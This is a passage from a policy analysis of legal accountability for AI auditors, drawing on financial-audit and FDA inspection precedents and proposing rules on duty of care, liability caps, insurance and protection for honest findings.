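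The SEC could act because the invented tests affected a listed company's accounts. If Kubient had shown the same reports to an AI auditor and recorded no revenue from them, Rule 13b2-2 would not have applied. An AI version of the rule could keep most of the wording and replace "financial statements" with "the audit's findings about the system". It should list model substitution and selective sampling as examples of misleading an auditor, because a developer might otherwise argue that a real model and real records can't mislead anyone.

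It should also let someone besides one regulator enforce it. Under the statute quoted in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7242*, only the SEC can bring civil proceedings over the ban, so a deceived auditor has to rely on the SEC to act.

### Making executives sign

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud involving management. Wilfully certifying a false report is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

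Signing a certification makes it harder for an executive to blame subordinates. The SEC's *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* included charges of false certification against both Kubient's chief executive and its finance chief. Weiss, the finance chief, later accepted a $30,000 fine and a three-year ban from running listed companies, without admitting the allegations. The fine is small, but he has to pay it himself, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate penalty such as Volkswagen's.

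Certification works less well if the executive can plausibly claim ignorance. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial for false certification under the Act. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

An AI developer's chief executive could certify that the auditor received the version of the model that the public uses, that the list the auditor sampled from included every relevant record, and that the company disclosed every change made during the audit. An executive can have someone check these narrow facts. A certificate that the model is "safe" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether an executive who signed it was lying or just optimistic.

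### The medicine that counts as adulterated

Since 2012, US law has treated a medicine as "adulterated", and therefore illegal to sell, if its maker "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to let inspectors in, even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found nothing wrong with the medicine. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

Normally a regulator has to prove that a product is bad, so a company with a bad product gains by hiding the evidence. The drug rule removes that advantage by treating the missing evidence as unfavourable. If a factory refuses inspection, its medicine legally counts as adulterated even if it is pure. This is stronger than a presumption, which the company could rebut by proving the medicine's purity. At the border, however, the rule works much like a presumption. The FDA (2026) maintains an alert for foreign factories that refuse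 inspection, and officials can detain their shipments without testing them, but an importer can try to show that a particular shipment is acceptable. The factory generally stays on the list until it is inspected.

Congress told the FDA to define obstruction, and the examples in the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) would be familiar to many AI auditors. They include:

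- supplying some of the requested records but not all of them
- redacting information that the inspector has a right to see
- deleting columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that nobody can search or sort the data
- stopping production so that the inspector can't watch it
- leaving the inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents or staff

A company can avoid the penalty by giving a reasonable explanation. For example, it may require inspectors to put on protective clothing before they enter a sterile area, or take extra time to gather a very large set of records.

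The FDA applied the rule to a Chinese ointment maker after an inspection in March 2024. Its warning letter, *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024), describes how the company blacked out critical settings in its production records, barred inspectors from a manufacturing room and stopped them photographing dirty machines labelled as clean. When asked for a list of corrective actions since 2016, the company supplied only those from 2024. Staff said top management required them to protect the information. The FDA declared the medicines adulterated and in August put the company's products on an import alert. Inspectors had also found poor manufacturing, and the alert was the one the FDA uses for firms that fail its manufacturing standards, so these consequences can't be attributed to obstruction alone.

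The rule works much better against open refusals than against hidden fraud. In August 2025, inspectors at a cough-drop factory in Xiamen asked for a logbook that had blank entries. Two days later, the company handed it over with the blanks filled in, according to the FDA's *Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan Biotechnology Co., Ltd* (2026). The inspectors knew the entries were new only because they had already seen the blanks. The FDA warned the company about obstruction, but its formal charge concerned insanitary conditions, including flies and a live cockroach.

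### A similar rule for AI

An AI statute could treat a system as having failed its audit if the developer delays, denies, limits or refuses access, or gives the auditor a different system from the one its users get. The failure would stand until an auditor completed the audit. A developer could avoid a failed result by giving a reasonable explanation and offering a workable alternative.

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so within 18 hours a ban on sales would cost it more than the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. A ban would also hurt customers who depend on the product. A sensible law might start by blocking new releases and new customers, and shut down an existing service only if the missing evidence concerned a serious danger.

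Someone other than the auditor should decide whether the developer obstructed the audit. Unlike FDA inspectors, who are public officials, private auditors could threaten to report a client in a dispute over fees. The auditor could report a developer's refusal to cooperate, and a regulator could rule on it within, say, ten days.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. However, the directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

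### Who can sue a careless auditor

The people who most need an audit to be accurate often did not pay for it. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) treats the auditor as the standard example of a gatekeeper, an intermediary whose checks help investors who lack information about a company. A careless auditor may even benefit its client while the investors lose money.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accountants at Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was actually insolvent. They gave the importer 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing it would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the lender could not sue the accountants for mere carelessness, because this could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for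 an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and a jury could treat extreme carelessness as evidence of fraud.

Later courts and legislatures set different limits on liability. The last column of the table shows how each approach would apply to an employer that bought an audited hiring tool.

| Approach | Who can sue the auditor | Could the employer sue under a similar AI rule? |
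|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* (1931) | The client, or others in cases of fraud | Only for fraud |
| *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, followed in many states | Also a limited group that the auditor knows will rely on the report | Yes, if the auditor knew that such customers would use it |
| New Jersey, 1983 to 1995 | Also anyone who foreseeably relied on the report for business | Yes |
| Securities Act of 1933, section 11 | Buyers of newly registered shares, unless the auditor proves that it took care | Yes, and the auditor would have to prove its care |
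| SEC Rule 10b-5, for ordinary share trading | Investors who prove deliberate or, in most courts, reckless deception | Only with the same proof |

A rejected job applicant would lose under nearly all these approaches, because applicants rarely see the audit and so can't say they relied on it.

Courts have been more generous to people with physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In Europe, courts disagreed about a certifier's liability for faulty breast implants. The French manufacturer PIP had used industrial silicone and hidden it from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV, while a Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021. People injured by an audited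 AI system might likewise be able to sue the auditor in some countries but not in others.

### Arthur Andersen and Wirecard

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services the previous year. As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in June. By the end of August, it had stopped auditing public companies.

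The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had only about 200 employees, down from 85,000 at its peak. The threat of criminal punishment and the loss of its clients had destroyed it before investors' claims could reach trial.

Andersen's collapse frightened other auditors, but it also reduced the number of big audit firms from five to four. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million, partly because a second collapse would have left large companies with very little choice of auditor. AI auditing also has too few firms already, and a government that destroyed one of the few organisations able to test advanced models would make the next audit worse.

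Germany has mostly protected auditors from ruinous claims. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, but the *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

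At the time, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence in auditing a listed company at €4 million, about 0.2% of the missing money. Shareholders who sued the auditor generally had to show something close to intent. In 2021, parliament raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

Thousands of Wirecard shareholders have sued EY. A Munich court ruled in February 2025 that a model case, which would have settled common questions for all of them, could not include the claims against EY. Germany's top civil court upheld that ruling in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Such claims fall outside the old law on model cases, as *Wirecard* (Schebitz, 2026) explains, so the court did not decide whether EY was careless. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the decision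 because they can now try to resume individual suits that had been on hold.

More than six years after Wirecard's collapse, its shareholders still have no final answer about EY's liability. A verdict in the Munich criminal trial is due on January 14, after four years, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026). An AI audit firm could easily close before a case this long ended.

### Does liability or inspection improve audits?

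The Gujarat trial randomly assigned how auditors were paid and selected, but nobody has randomly assigned auditors to legal regimes, so the evidence on liability is weaker. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compares audits of the same companies before and after they first sold shares to the public. Auditors face the strict section 11 standard for the earlier accounts and a looser one for later accounts. Under the strict standard, the accounts were more cautious and the auditors charged more. This is consistent with liability encouraging care, but the companies' unusual position just before selling shares could also have contributed.

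Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, studied a 1995 US law that made auditors harder to sue. After it passed, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that later went bankrupt. Auditors may have become careless, but some of the lost warnings could have been hedging against lawsuits. The sample contained only companies that failed, so it can't show how often auditors had previously put unnecessary warnings on healthy ones.

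From 2001, partners in UK audit firms could protect their personal assets by changing the firm's legal form. *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) nevertheless found no sign that audit quality fell after firms made the change. The firms could still be sued, so this is stronger evidence for protecting partners' personal assets than for abolishing liability.

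Reputation can discipline auditors too. In Japan, where investors rarely sued auditors, the government suspended the large firm ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006 over a client's fraud. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) reports that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. Those clients wanted an auditor that investors would trust. An AI company whose customers never read the audit would have less reason to leave an auditor with a damaged reputation.

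The case for outside inspection is somewhat stronger. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit US-listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years, and examines selected audits. Three studies used different comparisons:

- DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act. They tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get warnings from their new auditors.
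- Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that did and didn't let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and gave more warnings about companies' survival.
- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the staggered start of the inspections. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspections applied, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

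The countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, and investors' trust is only an indirect measure of quality. Still, the results of all three studies support inspection, and the studies have different weaknesses. The results are also consistent with those from Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully under a package that included back-checks.

Inspections haven't made financial audits reliable. PCAOB staff found that in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

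### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, now intends to revamp its inspections and a new standard for firms' quality control, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026). In July the PCAOB named a 12-member council on modernising inspections, and *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council* (Bramwell, 2026) lists the members.

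*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors. In November the board created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). These changes could produce a gentler regulator or a more expert one, and it is too early to tell which. The powers of a similar board for AI could also change with each administration, and studies of the PCAOB's old inspections may not describe the new ones.

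### How liability changes an auditor's choices

Suppose an AI auditor charges $2.5 million for an audit that costs it $1.5 million to do quickly or $2 million to do carefully. The chance that it later has to pay damages for a missed flaw is 3% after a quick audit and 1% after a careful one. The table shows its expected profit, in millions of dollars, under different limits on the damages. All the figures are invented.

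| Damages | Quick audit | Careful audit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Quick audit |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Careful audit |
| 1,000 | −29 | −9.5 | Decline the work |

Liability has the intended effect only if the damages are between $25 million and $50 million. Below that range, being careful costs the auditor more than it saves. Above it, even a careful auditor expects to lose money unless it raises its fee, which would have to exceed $12 million if the damages were $1 billion.

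A small non-profit with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so unlimited liability affects it much like a $5 million cap. It has little financial reason to choose the careful audit, although it might do so out of principle or to protect its reputation.

The auditor can also reduce its risk by doing the quick audit with a narrower scope and more disclaimers. If this cuts the chance of a successful claim to 0.5%, the auditor expects to make $0.8 million even with damages of $40 million, compared with $0.1 million from careful work. Tougher liability could therefore lead auditors to write longer disclaimers instead of running better tests, unless the law also sets a minimum scope.

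### Proposals for AI auditors

#### A duty of care

A statute could make AI auditors owe reasonable care to the people likely to rely on their reports, such as a hiring tool's business customers. It could extend that duty to people the system physically injures. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that without standard practices, auditors may face liability for false assurance. A judge would struggle to decide whether an auditor had tested enough for deception when experts disagree about how to test for it. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want professional auditors to follow established standards under government oversight. Courts could then judge auditors against those standards.

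Lawmakers could start before complete standards exist by requiring what any competent auditor can do, such as drawing their own samples, checking which version they tested and reporting any access they didn't get. EY's reported failure to ask the bank was a similarly basic mistake.

An auditor that took these steps should not have to pay for what the company successfully hid. If a court holds the auditor partly responsible, the company should reimburse the auditor. A damages clause in their contract could require this, but a statute would also protect auditors that lacked the bargaining power to get such a clause.

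#### Caps on damages

A cap on auditors' liability would keep small audit firms in the market and make insurance affordable. Critics can point to Wirecard, where the cap was tiny compared with the missing money. A cap set as a multiple of the audit fee also gives the cheapest audits the least liability. A fixed minimum for the cap, with no cap for deliberate or reckless misconduct, would address both problems reasonably well.

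Lawmakers should be especially wary of capping an auditor's liability while also protecting the developer, because a victim might then be unable to recover much from either. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that audits can be prerequisites for immunity from liability.

#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would ensure that an auditor could pay a claim. Insurers might also demand better records and charge careless auditors more. But if insurers can't tell careful auditors from careless ones, all auditors will pay the same premium, and none will gain much by being careful. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

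After Enron, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure their financial statements and that the insurer hire the auditor. In an AI version, the auditor would be chosen by an insurer that loses money if the audit is wrong. This would remove the main conflict of interest without having a government agency assign auditors. However, the insurer would care only about losses the policy covers. It might pay for thorough tests of a medical chatbot but ignore bias in a hiring tool if rejected applicants seldom sue.

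#### Protection for honest findings

AI auditors currently face more legal risk from publishing a harsh report than a lenient one. A developer can sue over a harsh report for defamation or breach of confidence, while people misled by a lenient one may have no claim against the auditor. Making auditors liable for careless approval would reduce this imbalance, as would a law protecting them from their clients' lawsuits when they publish a finding in good faith or report obstruction to a regulator.

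Developers could reasonably object that a false accusation of deception might ruin a product launch. The protection should therefore not apply if the auditor knew that its finding was false or recklessly ignored the evidence. Because a non-profit auditor could go bankrupt defending a case it would win, the law should also let judges dismiss weak claims early and make the companies that bring them pay the auditor's legal costs.
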